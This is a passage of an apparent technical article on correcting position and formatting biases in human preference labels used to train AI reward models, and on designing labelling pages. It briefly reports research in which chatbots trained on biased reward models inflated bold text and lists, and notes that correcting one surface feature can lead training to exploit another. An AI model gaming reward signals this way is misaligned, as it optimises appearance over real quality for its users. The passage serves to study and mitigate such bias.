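For most labels, the most practical standard is the average over both orders among raters who have read both answers. It removes a shared preference for one side, and nobody has to know what raters would have thought without a screen. Asking raters to reflect on every pair would take too long, but a developer could try it on a small sample. If raters who reflect usually settle on the same answer whichever order they saw first, they probably have a real preference that the average doesn't show. If they remain divided or keep changing their minds, a score difference near zero fairly describes what they think.

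## What biased labels do to a reward model, and how to correct for them in the statistics

A standard reward model scores each answer separately, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes, so it can't learn to prefer one side of the screen. Raters' bias towards the left can affect the model in only two ways. It makes the labels noisier, and if one kind of answer appears on the left more often, the model learns to prefer that kind.

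Generative reward models that read both answers together can favor an answer because of its position. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes one that at first tended to score the second answer higher. During reinforcement learning, the share of comparisons in which it preferred the second answer moved to about 50% on average, but it still varied from batch to batch until the developers added a correction for position.

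### The position term

Write Δ for the true score difference between answers A and B, and b for the position term, which here is the advantage of being on the left. Then

P(A chosen when on the left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ + b)))

P(A chosen when on the right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ − b)))

If the page randomises the order, raters choose A at the average of these two rates. The table shows the results for a true gap of 1.

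| b | Comparable to | A chosen on the left | A chosen on the right | Average | Gap implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No position effect | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.13 | The whole imbalance in HelpSteer2-Preference | 75.6% | 70.5% | 73.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.36 | The original Caltech result for faces | 79.6% | 65.5% | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| 1.8 | Copilot Arena | 94.3% | 31.0% | 62.6% | 0.52 |
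| 2 | | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% | 0.45 |

Randomising the order of the answers ensures that neither gains from its position overall, but it shrinks the measured gap between them. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that, under this model, the average preference over both orders is always closer to 50% than the true preference, but never on the wrong side of 50%. The shrinkage is negligible for position effects as small as those found among paid raters, but with a position effect of b = 2, the reward model learns less than half of the true gap.

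Developers can't correct the scores by multiplying them all by the same factor, because small gaps shrink more than large ones. With b = 2, a gap of 0.1 shrinks to 42% of its true size, while a gap of 4 shrinks to 68%. The measured gaps are also inconsistent with each other. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1. Each gap is measured as 0.45, for a total of 0.90, but comparing A with C directly gives 1.05, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons. Cai and colleagues show that this happens for almost any three answers, although the best compromise may still fit closely.

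A large position effect also wastes labels. With b = 2, measuring a gap of 1 as precisely as without a position effect takes about 3.2 times as many labels if the analyst ignores which side each answer was on, but only 1.6 times as many if the analyst uses that information. (Both figures assume that b is already known from other pairs.)

### When one model is always on the same side

Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one and always shows the new model's answer on the left. The labels then measure Δ + b, the difference in quality plus the bias toward the left. If the two models are equally good and b is 0.36, the new model wins 59% of the time. If the new model is worse by 0.2, it still wins 54% of the time. Collecting more labels reduces the random error but not the bias.

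The reward model then learns to reward the new model's style. If the new model uses more lists, for example, lists can score higher even if no rater preferred them.

A partial imbalance has a similar but smaller effect. If the new model is on the left in three quarters of the pairs, it wins 54.5% of the time against an equally good model.

### Gaze drawn by position and gaze drawn by content

A rater might look longer at an answer because it is on the left or because it has bold headings. If the two answers swap sides, attention drawn by position shifts to the other answer, while attention drawn by the headings stays with the same one. Randomising the order therefore balances out attention drawn by position, but not attention drawn by content.

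To include both in the model, write the score difference as

Δ + bs + cf

where s is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The variable f is 1 if only A has bold text, −1 if only B has it, and 0 otherwise, and c is the advantage that bold text gives. Randomising makes s average out to zero, but f stays the same whichever side A is on. Suppose two answers are equally good, b is 0.36 and c is 0.3. Over both orders, raters choose the bold answer 57% of the time, which implies a gap of 0.29. Almost all of c remains in the labels, and because the reward model reads the text, it can learn to reward bold.

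It is less clear that c is a bias, because bold headings may help a reader find the right paragraph, which is a good reason to prefer the answer, but may also make a weak answer look thorough.

There is evidence that raters' choices are associated with formatting, but gaze may have nothing to do with it. The recordings by Chang and colleagues suggest that position draws attention, but no published eye-tracking study seems to have tested whether raters look longer at bold text or lists in AI answers and choose those answers as a result.

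### Format in human and model preferences

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared the winning and losing answers in several preference datasets. The human votes below come from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, and the GPT-4 verdicts come from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions.

| | Humans: chosen | Humans: rejected | GPT-4: chosen | GPT-4: rejected |
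|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Contains bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |

These figures imply that when only one of two answers had bold text, people chose that answer at least 63% of the time. But we can't conclude from these votes that bold text caused the preference, because better models may also use more of it. Length has the same problem. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites a finding that the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

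Zhang and colleagues tested AI models with pairs of answers that were identical except for one kind of formatting, using 200 pairs for each kind. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model called FsfairX preferred the version with bold text 95.5% of the time and the version with a list 68.5%, but the version with emojis only 15%. The researchers did not show these pairs to people, so we can't tell how much of the models' preference for formatting came from human raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared models with people on pairs that isolate surface features, and the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

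A reward model needs very few examples to learn a preference for formatting. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 pairs from which they had removed all answers with bold text or lists, then added pairs in which the formatted version of an answer always won.

| Pairs added | Formatting | Reward model prefers formatted version |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bold | 57.5% |
| About 500 (0.7%) | Bold | 88.0% |
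| None | List | 51.0% |
| About 100 (0.14%) | List | 71.5% |
| About 500 (0.7%) | List | 77.5% |

The answers in each added pair differ only in formatting and the labels are always consistent, so these pairs give the reward model a very clear signal about formatting. Ordinary labels give a less direct signal because the two answers differ in many other ways. The experiment shows how easily a reward model can learn a preference for formatting, but it doesn't measure how much of that preference existing models have learned from raters.

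Further training can make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues point out that a chatbot can add bold text much more easily than it can improve its content. When they trained a chatbot using the biased reward models, its answers contained more bold text and lists.

### Estimating the position term from the labels

The most direct correction for position is to estimate b together with the scores and then leave it out when using the scores. For a reward model, the loss for one label becomes

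loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected + bs)))]

where s is now 1 if the chosen answer was on the left and −1 if it was on the right. Training fits one extra number, which the developer discards afterwards. A large reward model can partly memorise its training labels, so it is safer to check b on labels it hasn't seen. *BA-DPO* (2026) also corrects for raters' biases in the formula for the choice probabilities, which allows developers to use the correction in direct preference optimisation.

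This only works if the developer has recorded the positions and they vary enough to separate b from Δ. If there are only two models and the new one is always on the left, raising b and lowering Δ by the same amount fits the labels equally well. With three models, a fixed order can be enough. Suppose A is always to the left of B and C, and B is always to the left of C. Let Δ₁ be the gap between A and B, and Δ₂ the gap between B and C. Comparing A with B measures Δ₁ + b, comparing B with C measures Δ₂ + b, and comparing A with C measures Δ₁ + Δ₂ + b. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives b. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. However, the method assumes that the gaps add up exactly, and any departure from this ends up in the estimate of b. Randomising the order avoids the problem.

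Cai and colleagues tested the position term on more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 AI judges. They then made the order very uneven by swapping only 5% of the pairs, and added eight artificial judges that chose by position alone. Methods that ignored order got worse at predicting human choices, while those with a position term for each judge remained stable. But the researchers gave the human raters no position term, so their method treats any position bias in the human labels as real preference.

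### Raters and pairs with different biases

A single b for all raters misses those who lean in opposite directions. Giving each rater a separate b solves this in principle, but requires many labels. If the typical gap is 1, the standard error of a rater's b is about 0.5 with 20 labels, 0.23 with 100 and 0.07 with 1,000. For raters with few labels, it is better to pull the estimates toward the group average, since most of the apparent differences between them will be due to chance.

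Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, model the bias differently. In their model, FactorBT, each rater judges some pairs on their content and decides the rest by irrelevant features, such as the side of the screen. The position term instead shifts every choice a little. Both models can predict the same bias between equally good answers and still differ when one answer is clearly better:

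| Model | Equal answers: A on left / right | A ahead by 3: A on left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Position term of 0.2 | 55% / 45% | 96% / 94% |
| 10% of choices always go to the left | 55% / 45% | 96% / 86% |

Pairs with a clear winner can therefore show which statistical model fits better. If position still changes many choices between a good answer and a bad one, some raters are probably not comparing the answers at all. The second model fits the early Copilot Arena figures no better than a single position term does. It predicts that the percentage-point gap between two AI models will be the same in both positions, but Claude's lead over Gemini was much larger in the bottom position.

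Bugakova and colleagues tested FactorBT on 13,856 judgments by 624 people about which of two passages was harder to read. They added simulated raters who always chose the first passage, up to the number of real raters. Only FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable. The test suited FactorBT because the simulated raters behaved just as the model assumes. In a comparison of search results, they also added simulated raters who always favoured one search engine. A model with no terms for bias then seemed more stable than FactorBT.

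*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model, in which a rater either judges a pair carefully or tosses a coin. If the answers appear in random order and nobody records that order, a rater who always clicks on the left without reading them produces labels as random as coin tosses. A developer who records the order can identify this rater and retrain or replace them.

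### Combining labels from both orders

If raters see each pair in both orders, a developer can average the two labels. Two votes for A become a label of 1, two votes for B become 0, and a split becomes 0.5. The reward model learns to predict these "soft labels". Averaging cancels the advantage of either side, but it also shrinks the estimated gap, as in the first table. With a true gap of 1 and b = 2, 71% of pairs get a label of 0.5, even though A is better in all of them.

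Cai and colleagues show that averaging the log-odds across the two orders recovers the true gap. In this example, raters choose A 95.3% of the time on the left and 26.9% on the right, so the log-odds are 3 and −1, which average to 1. But this method takes many labels for each pair in each order, because a single label gives a choice rate of 0% or 100%, for which the log-odds are infinite. For most human data, fitting the position term across all pairs is more practical.

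Another option is to keep only the pairs on which both labels agree. This overstates the gap. In the same example, A wins 88% of the remaining pairs, which implies a gap of 2 instead of 1. The reason is that the odds of two independent choices multiply:

exp(Δ + b) × exp(Δ − b) = exp(2Δ)

The position term cancels, so halving the gap gives the right answer for any value of b, but the correction loses 71% of the pairs. It also fails if raters remember the pair and repeat their first choice, because the two labels are then no longer independent.

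### Adjusting ratings by regression

When raters grade answers instead of choosing between them, a developer can estimate the average effect of each position and subtract it. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. Experienced workers graded five AI responses to each of a set of tasks from their own jobs, on a scale of 1 to 9. The researchers showed the responses in a fixed order for the first 12,640 ratings and in random order for the other 48,205. They used a regression to estimate the effects of position and of the change to random order, then adjusted the earlier ratings.

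The adjustment barely changed their main result, which is how quickly AI success falls as tasks get longer. The slope was −0.269 before the adjustment and −0.263 after. But the slope was −0.361 in the fixed-order data and −0.243 in the random-order data, a difference about three times its standard error. The fixed-order data all came before the random-order data, so this difference could come from the order or from changes in the participants and tasks.

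The adjustment has two other problems. The published formula adds the estimated position effect to each rating, although removing the effect would mean subtracting it. The formula also uses an effect estimated from the fixed-order data. If the same AI models tended to appear in the same positions, this estimate includes real differences between the models. Estimating the effect from the randomised ratings would avoid this.

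The researchers counted a response as a success if its adjusted rating was at least 7. Since the original ratings are whole numbers, lowering them all by 0.1 would turn every 7 into a failure, while raising them all by 0.1 would change nothing. Putting position directly into the model that predicts success would be safer.

### Giving some labels more weight

Search engine researchers use inverse-propensity weighting to correct for how rarely people look at results far down the page. If users look at the third result 40% of the time, each click on it gets a weight of 1/0.4, or 2.5. For comparison labels, the developer can weight each choice by 1 divided by how often raters choose that side when the two answers are equally good. With b = 2, they choose the left 88.1% of the time, so a left choice gets a weight of 1.14 and a right choice gets 8.39.

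With a true gap of 1 and random order, the weighted totals are

for A: 0.953 × 1.14 + 0.269 × 8.39 = 3.34

for B: 0.731 × 1.14 + 0.047 × 8.39 = 1.23

A gets 73.1% of the total weight, the same as it would without a position effect. The correction is exact for any gap and any b, provided the position term is the right model and the shares come from pairs of equally good responses. If the developer instead uses the overall share for the left, 84.2% here, A gets only 70.8%. Large weights also make the result noisier. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 labels with these weights give about as much precision as 430 unweighted ones.

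The weights would be different if users skipped an answer. Suppose a programmer always reads the top suggestion, reads the bottom one only 40% of the time, and accepts the top one whenever they haven't read the bottom one. Only votes for the bottom suggestion are then sure to reflect a comparison, so comparing how often each model wins at the bottom gives the right result. This would justify Mittal and colleagues' decision to keep only those votes. But if users read both suggestions and the position term is 2, the same filter makes a model that should win 73% of the time appear to win 85%. Eye tracking could show which case applies, but no weighting can help if users never look at the bottom suggestion.

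*SCOPE* (2025) also uses inverse weights, but to test language models on multiple-choice questions. It measures how often a model picks each option when there is no real question, then puts correct answers more often in the positions the model tends to avoid. This method can't be used with preference labels because nobody knows in advance which answer is better.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, reduce the influence of labels that look biased. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The choice probability and the weight w are then

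P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(rA − rB)))

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ sets how suspicious a label must be before it loses influence and k sets how sharply its influence falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a label with D = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

A test of this method used questions with known answers and simulated labels in which the biased answer won three times out of four. A language model trained with the weights gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for standard training and 42.4% before any training. But the method depends on the judge recognising the bias. For biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with standard training. For the four biases where it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy was at most one point higher.

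Horter and colleagues did not test position bias, and their judge would probably miss it. A rater who clicks on the left without reading will often pick a good answer, and nothing in the text shows that the rater didn't read it. To find such labels, the judge would need other information, such as how long the rater spent on each answer.

### Correcting for format

A developer could treat length or bold text like position, by estimating its effect and leaving it out of the scores. But while a page can assign positions at random, an answer may be longer because it is more complete, so removing everything correlated with length can also remove some of the effect of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two methods, one that balances lengths in the training data and one that separates length from the rest of the score. Both weakened the link between length and score but made the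 reward model less accurate overall, and its failure rate more than doubled on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer. The paper also argues that correcting one surface feature can lead training to exploit another.

Deleting formatted examples has similar drawbacks. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), filtering reduced the preference for bold text and lists, but the reward model's score on RewardBench fell substantially. Two methods that changed the training instead of deleting examples brought the preference close to 50%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects an already trained reward model for five stylistic features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks.

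A reward model should choose the formatted version over the plain one 50% of the time only if formatting is worth nothing to readers. *BiasReducer* (2026) avoids this assumption by testing on real votes in which people preferred the shorter or plainer answer. A reward model that simply favors formatting will fail this test, but one that always prefers plain answers would pass, so developers also need votes in which people preferred the formatted answer.

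A developer can measure how much formatting changes raters' choices by showing them the same answer with and without bold text, randomly placing each version on the left or right. Differences in content can't explain the result. An eye tracker could show whether raters look longer at the bold version. A second group could read one version each and answer questions about it. If the bold version helps them find the right information, the reward model should keep at least some of its preference for bold.

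## Choosing the layout and order of comparisons

Preventing position bias on the labelling page is usually easier than correcting for it afterwards. But researchers have tested few page designs on people who compare AI answers, so much of the practical advice has to come from other kinds of labelling and from psychology.

| Decision | Sensible default | Tested on raters of AI answers | Inferred from other evidence |
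|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Compare side by side | Grading alone or comparing | Side by side, stacked or one after the other |
| Sides | Show each pair in both orders | Random sides | How many pairs to repeat |
| Visibility | Same width, same moment, equal keys | Top place and easier key together, for code | Each feature separately |
| Full reading | Minimum time in proportion to length | A page that splits answers into claims | Minimum times and reading questions |
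| Ties | Separate "about equal" and "can't tell" | How often raters use ties | Whether ties reduce position bias |
| Order of tasks | A different random order for each rater | Very little | Carry-over and fatigue |

### Comparing answers or grading them alone

Raters can see two answers side by side, one above the other or one after the other, or they can grade each answer alone. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared grading answers alone with choosing between two. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference dataset, with two students per pair. Every student did two tasks on the same answers. In one, they graded each answer alone from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers and chose A, B or neither.

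The difference in reliability between comparisons and grades was small here, although developers often assume that comparisons are more reliable. Two students made the same choice on 59% of pairs when they compared the answers directly, and on 54% when the researchers worked out the preferences from the grades. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.40 and 0.38, respectively.

The two tasks often produced different labels, however. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by the same student's grades on only 60% of pairs, and on 12% the student favoured opposite answers. Nobody repeated either task, so some of the mismatch may be the students' ordinary inconsistency. Still, a developer shouldn't mix labels from the two formats as if they measured the same thing.

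Grades can also help check for position bias. In the comparison task, the students preferred answer A in 43% of cases and answer B in 37%. The A answers also received the top grade more often when students saw each answer on its own (23% compared with 16%), so they were probably better. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that position didn't cause the imbalance, but they don't test whether quality explains all of it.

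Grading two answers separately takes slightly more reading than comparing them, because the rater has to read the prompt for each answer. At the average lengths in PreferRead, the dataset of mouse-tracked reading, a comparison involves 356 words and two separate grades involve 440. Grading takes less work when a prompt has many answers, since five answers need only five grades but comparing every pair takes ten comparisons.

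Grading answers one at a time avoids left-right bias, but the previous answer can still affect the next grade. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, analysed scores that online workers gave to machine translations. Translations that followed a poor one scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than those that followed a good one. The difference was still 0.12 after averaging the scores of 15 workers, because they had all seen the translations in the same order.

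Some projects collect both grades and comparisons. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters first grade each answer on matters such as factual grounding and safety, then compare the answers side by side. This makes raters consider both answers before they choose, but the grading may influence the comparison. For example, in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), people labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech when they answered two questions on one screen, and 46.6% when the questions were on separate screens with hate speech first. Projects that use both formats should therefore keep the same question order throughout, or randomise the order and record it.

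No published experiment seems to have compared all three layouts (side by side, stacked and one after the other) using the same AI answers. Side by side is the safest guess. Showing answers one after the other makes raters rely on memory and stops them from going back, which PreferRead's raters often did. Stacking can push the lower answer off the screen, and it puts the upper one both first and nearest to the prompt.

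The main drawback of showing answers side by side is that it needs a wide screen. On a phone, the columns become too narrow to read, so many pages stack the answers automatically. It's simpler to require raters to use a laptop or desktop computer. If raters with narrow windows choose the first answer more often than other raters do, the page is probably changing its layout without the developer knowing.

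### Assigning sides and repeating pairs

A computer can easily assign the sides at random, but the split may still be uneven by chance. If a rater judges 20 pairs, a new model's answer will usually appear on the left between 6 and 14 times. Counterbalancing puts the new model's answer on the left in exactly ten pairs, in a shuffled order so that the rater can't learn a pattern.

Each pair should also appear in both orders, which is easy with two raters per pair. With three raters and a majority vote, at least two will see the same order. Suppose raters choose the left answer 55% of the time when two answers are equally good. If all three raters see the same order, the left answer wins the vote 57.5% of the time. If one of them sees the opposite order, the answer that was on the left twice wins 52.5% of the time. The developer should therefore give each model the extra left-hand showing equally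 often across pairs.

Repeating pairs takes more work, because someone has to judge each pair again. It is mainly useful for finding raters who favor opposite screen positions, since a bias that raters share is already visible in the ordinary labels. If a team repeated 500 pairs in swapped order and 500 in the original order, it would usually detect a difference of about 8 percentage points between the two sets in how often raters change their minds.

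*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows how to include such repeats. People rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order. No rating changed by more than one point. But similarity doesn't depend on which answer comes first, so this result is weak evidence about how stable preferences are.

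The same study included pairs of identical answers to check attention, and raters gave them the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. In a preference task, identical pairs would also measure position bias directly, because the two answers differ only in position. Raters should know in advance that some pairs may be identical, or they may think the page is broken.

Agreement between different parts of a dataset is a poor substitute for these checks. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people judge advertising in AI answers, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves. The preferences estimated from each half matched closely, with a reliability of at least 0.966. If every rater had seen the same answer on the left, both halves would have contained the same bias and still matched. *LLMAdBench* avoided this problem by randomising the order.

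### Giving both answers the same visibility

Both answers should have the same width, font and starting height. If the page converts formatting symbols into headings and bold text for one answer, it should do so for the other. Both answers should appear at the same time. If the page shows text as the models write it, raters can start reading the faster model's answer first and may guess which model it is.

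The keys or buttons for choosing each option should be equally easy to use, and no option should be selected in advance. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a four-key arrangement for comparing two screen designs. Keys 1 and 2 record a strong and a weak preference for the left design, and keys 3 and 4 record a weak and a strong preference for the right.

Copilot Arena shows how large the effect can be when one suggestion has both the top place and the easier key, but researchers haven't tested these features separately on raters. Making responses equally visible takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to wait for such a test. If a bias appears, reversing the keys for a random half of raters, as in the test suggested for Copilot Arena, would show whether the keys cause it.

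### Getting raters to read to the end

PreferRead's raters skipped more of the rejected answer than of the chosen one, mostly near the end. Designers can discourage skipping by setting a minimum reading time, keeping the buttons inactive until the ends of both answers have been on the screen, or asking questions about the later parts. No published test shows that any of these methods improves preference labels.

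A minimum time before raters can choose works best as protection against clicking without reading. It should depend on the length of the answers, because a fixed limit is too short for long answers and annoying for short ones. Raters can still wait without reading, so a cluster of choices just after the buttons become active is a warning sign that some may be doing this.

Asking raters questions about what they read measures attention more directly. *LLMAdBench* used an attention check with a verifiable answer, and a team could adapt this by asking about something in the last third of one response. The question should come after the rater has chosen, so that it doesn't draw attention to that response before the choice. Questions should cover the left and right responses equally often. If each question takes 20 seconds and one comparison in ten includes one, they add about two seconds to the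 average comparison.

Forcing raters to look at both answers equally could create a new distortion. People normally look longer at what they find better, but in experiments that made them look at one option for longer, they also became slightly more likely to choose it. Making raters keep looking at an answer they have already rejected could likewise make them more likely to choose it, or it could expose more of its faults. It also leaves them less time to check the answer they prefer.

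If raters spend equal time on two answers of different lengths, they have less time per word for the longer one. If one answer has 300 words and the other 150, a minute for each allows 0.2 seconds per word for the first and 0.4 for the second. The page should therefore set a minimum time for each answer but let raters spend the rest of their time as they like.

It also matters when the choice buttons become active. If they activate as soon as the rater reaches the end of the second answer, an impatient rater will always choose just after looking at that answer. Experiments that controlled where people looked last suggest that this could give the second answer a small advantage. Recording which answer the rater looked at last would show whether this happens.

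### Splitting answers into claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) made comparisons easier instead of forcing people to read more. Its page uses GPT-4 to split each answer into short claims, each with one piece of information. A second model scores how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the page shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two answers, and pointing at a claim highlights its counterpart.

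The researchers recruited 160 people online. Each person compared five pairs of answers on an ordinary page and five on the new one, and half of them saw the new page first. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the labels in Anthropic's public dataset.

| | Ordinary page | Claim-by-claim page |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all participants | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Accuracy gain among less certain participants | | 6.4 points |
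| Average extra time per comparison | | 18 seconds |

If the gain of 4.7 points is real, it matters more than its size suggests, because raters with accuracy close to 60% are only a little better than guessing. With the ordinary page, a team would need about twice as many labels to identify the better answer with the same confidence. The extra 18 seconds per comparison would add only 50 hours over 10,000 comparisons.

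But the study used only ten pairs, all from ordinary conversations that needed no specialist knowledge, and the P value of 0.029 doesn't measure how well the page would work on other pairs. Participants also spent longer on the new page, so extra reading time could explain some of the gain. A better control would slow people down by 18 seconds on the ordinary page. The original labels may also be wrong, so higher agreement with them doesn't necessarily mean better judgment.

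The page also directs raters' attention, which a neutral layout is meant to avoid. If the relevance model scores a safety warning too low, the warning appears in lighter grey for every rater. Randomising the sides won't cancel this out, because the warning is lighter on whichever side it appears. A team could test for this effect by showing a random half of raters all the claims in the same colour.

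Shi and colleagues say that *DxHF* isn't suited to judging tone, style or coherence. It lets raters switch from the claims to the full text, and *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes this option as part of the design. Some participants found the claims distracting for simple comparisons. *DxHF* is probably best used for long factual answers, with each switch recorded so that the developer can compare labels from both views.

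New tools can also make labels less consistent. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, gave six trained raters a page that let them highlight matching words in an article and its summaries. Agreement fell from 0.59 on the old page to 0.46 on the new one. The highlighting may not have caused the drop, because the raters had used the old page for six months and the new page also asked them to rank several summaries instead of choosing the best. Agreement had risen to 0.52 by the last 100 judgments.

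All six raters called the highlighting useful, though one had never used it. The researchers suspect that raters who depended on the company for work felt they should praise the tool. Logs of what raters do are therefore better evidence than their opinions of a new page, and a pilot should continue until raters are used to the page.

### Ties and "can't tell"

When raters have to choose between two equally good answers, their choice can easily depend on where the answers appear on the page. Letting raters mark such pairs as ties might therefore remove most of the bias, but nobody has tested this by randomly giving some raters a tie option.

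The disadvantage is that raters have different ideas of what counts as a tie. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people judge 120 pairs of AI answers, then excluded one person who agreed less with the others. Among the remaining five, 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two people both chose a side, they agreed well (an average kappa of 0.68). Showing raters examples of pairs that should count as ties would help bring their standards closer together.

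A tie button also gives tired raters an easy way to avoid choosing. A rater may be doing this if their share of ties rises during a session, or if they mark a tie when one answer contains an obvious error.

Developers also have to decide what a tie means. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied about 160,000 votes from public sites where people compare two AI models, and 30% to 40% of the votes were draws. Draws were about 1.37 times as likely when the prompt was very easy, and 1.35 times as likely when it was highly objective. The gap between the two models' overall ratings had little effect on the likelihood of a draw. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings slightly improved predictions of later votes.

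Tang and colleagues' result is a good reason not to treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally capable. But it doesn't justify dropping ties from reward model training, because a reward model scores particular answers. If two models both give the correct capital of France, their answers should get about the same score.

The Bradley-Terry model has to be extended to include ties. In a common version, with Δ as the score of A minus the score of B,

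P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + k exp(−Δ))

P(B chosen) = 1 / (1 + k exp(Δ))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If k is 1, there are no ties. If k is 3, two equal answers tie half the time. With k = 3 and a score difference of 2, raters choose A 71% of the time, choose B 4% of the time and call a tie 25% of the time. The position term can be added to Δ as usual.

*Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for AI video, uses a model of this kind. The paper reports that standard Bradley-Terry training often gives tied pairs sizeable score differences, while the version with ties keeps them near zero. Less preference data with ties has been available for text. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) both note the lack of such human datasets, and the second adds that labelling guidelines usually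 exclude ties.

Raters should have separate buttons for "about equal" and "can't tell". "About equal" is evidence that the two answers' scores are close, while "can't tell" only means that this rater couldn't judge, perhaps because they don't know enough about a subject such as tax law. The developer can train on the "about equal" labels and send the "can't tell" comparisons to another rater. For a random tenth of ties, the page can also ask which answer the rater would pick if they had to. If most of these picks are on the same side of the screen, position is influencing raters when they see no difference.

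### The order of tasks in a session

One comparison can influence the next in either direction. A poor pair may make the next answers look better by contrast, or raters may stay close to their last judgment. Raters may also expect the choices to even out. In one task that Mathur and colleagues analysed, people read about two events and judged which had happened first. After people gave one of the two labels, the odds that they gave it again fell by about 40%, which would turn a 50% chance into 37.5%. If raters of AI answers do the same, someone who has just chosen the left answer three times may lean toward the right.

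With a fixed order, carry-over biases the same comparison in the same way every time. Giving every rater a separate random order turns carry-over into noise that averages out, at no extra cost. Among the more reliable workers who scored translations, carry-over was about three times as strong in the first third of a batch as in the last, so a few practice comparisons should help raters settle into the task.

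Judgments can also drift during a session. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) found that people were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet in a batch as hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it as offensive. The researchers suggest fatigue or boredom as the cause, but they can't confirm this from their data.

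Over several weeks, the changes can be much larger. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which the researchers interpret as working on autopilot.

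The three students agreed almost perfectly (0.98) on tweets they labelled within a minute of each other, but much less (0.65) when their labels were more than a day apart. The researchers recommend closer timing, but students who labelled the same tweet in the same minute may have been sitting together and talking, in which case high agreement would suggest that their labels weren't independent.

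Speed was a poor warning sign of unreliable labels, so it is a better reason to check someone's labels than to delete them. Abdulmumin and colleagues found no link between speed and agreement. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of AI stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept one unusually fast participant, a professional reader whose pace was steady and whose ratings didn't distort the results.

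Breaks are sensible, but there is little evidence on how long they should be. The people who labelled memes for *BanglaMemeX* (2026) worked for 45 to 50 minutes, then took a compulsory break of 10 to 15 minutes. The project set a daily limit of about 40 to 50 memes after labellers reported losing concentration beyond that point. It didn't compare this schedule with any other.

Distressing material may affect raters differently from ordinary tiredness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the chance of choosing such an answer by 15 percentage points in those labels, the overall chance rises by 3 points, and collecting more labels does not remove this shift.

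This is a hypothesis, and the paper has no data from raters. It does suggest recording session length, gaps between judgments and the recent share of distressing prompts. If the order of tasks is random, a developer can compare choices made just after distressing prompts with choices made after neutral ones. Any consistent difference would be hard to explain by the content of the pairs. Random order can't reveal the effects of months of such work, so to study those the developer would need records of each rater's earlier work.

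### A plan for 10,000 labels

Suppose a developer wants to compare a new chatbot with an old one on 5,000 prompts. Two raters judge each pair of answers, one with the new chatbot's answer on the left and the other with it on the right, which gives 10,000 labels. Each of 250 raters judges 40 pairs, split across two sessions at least three days apart. The new chatbot's answer is on the left for half of each rater's pairs, and each rater sees their pairs in a separate random order.

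Each rater also gets eight extra comparisons:

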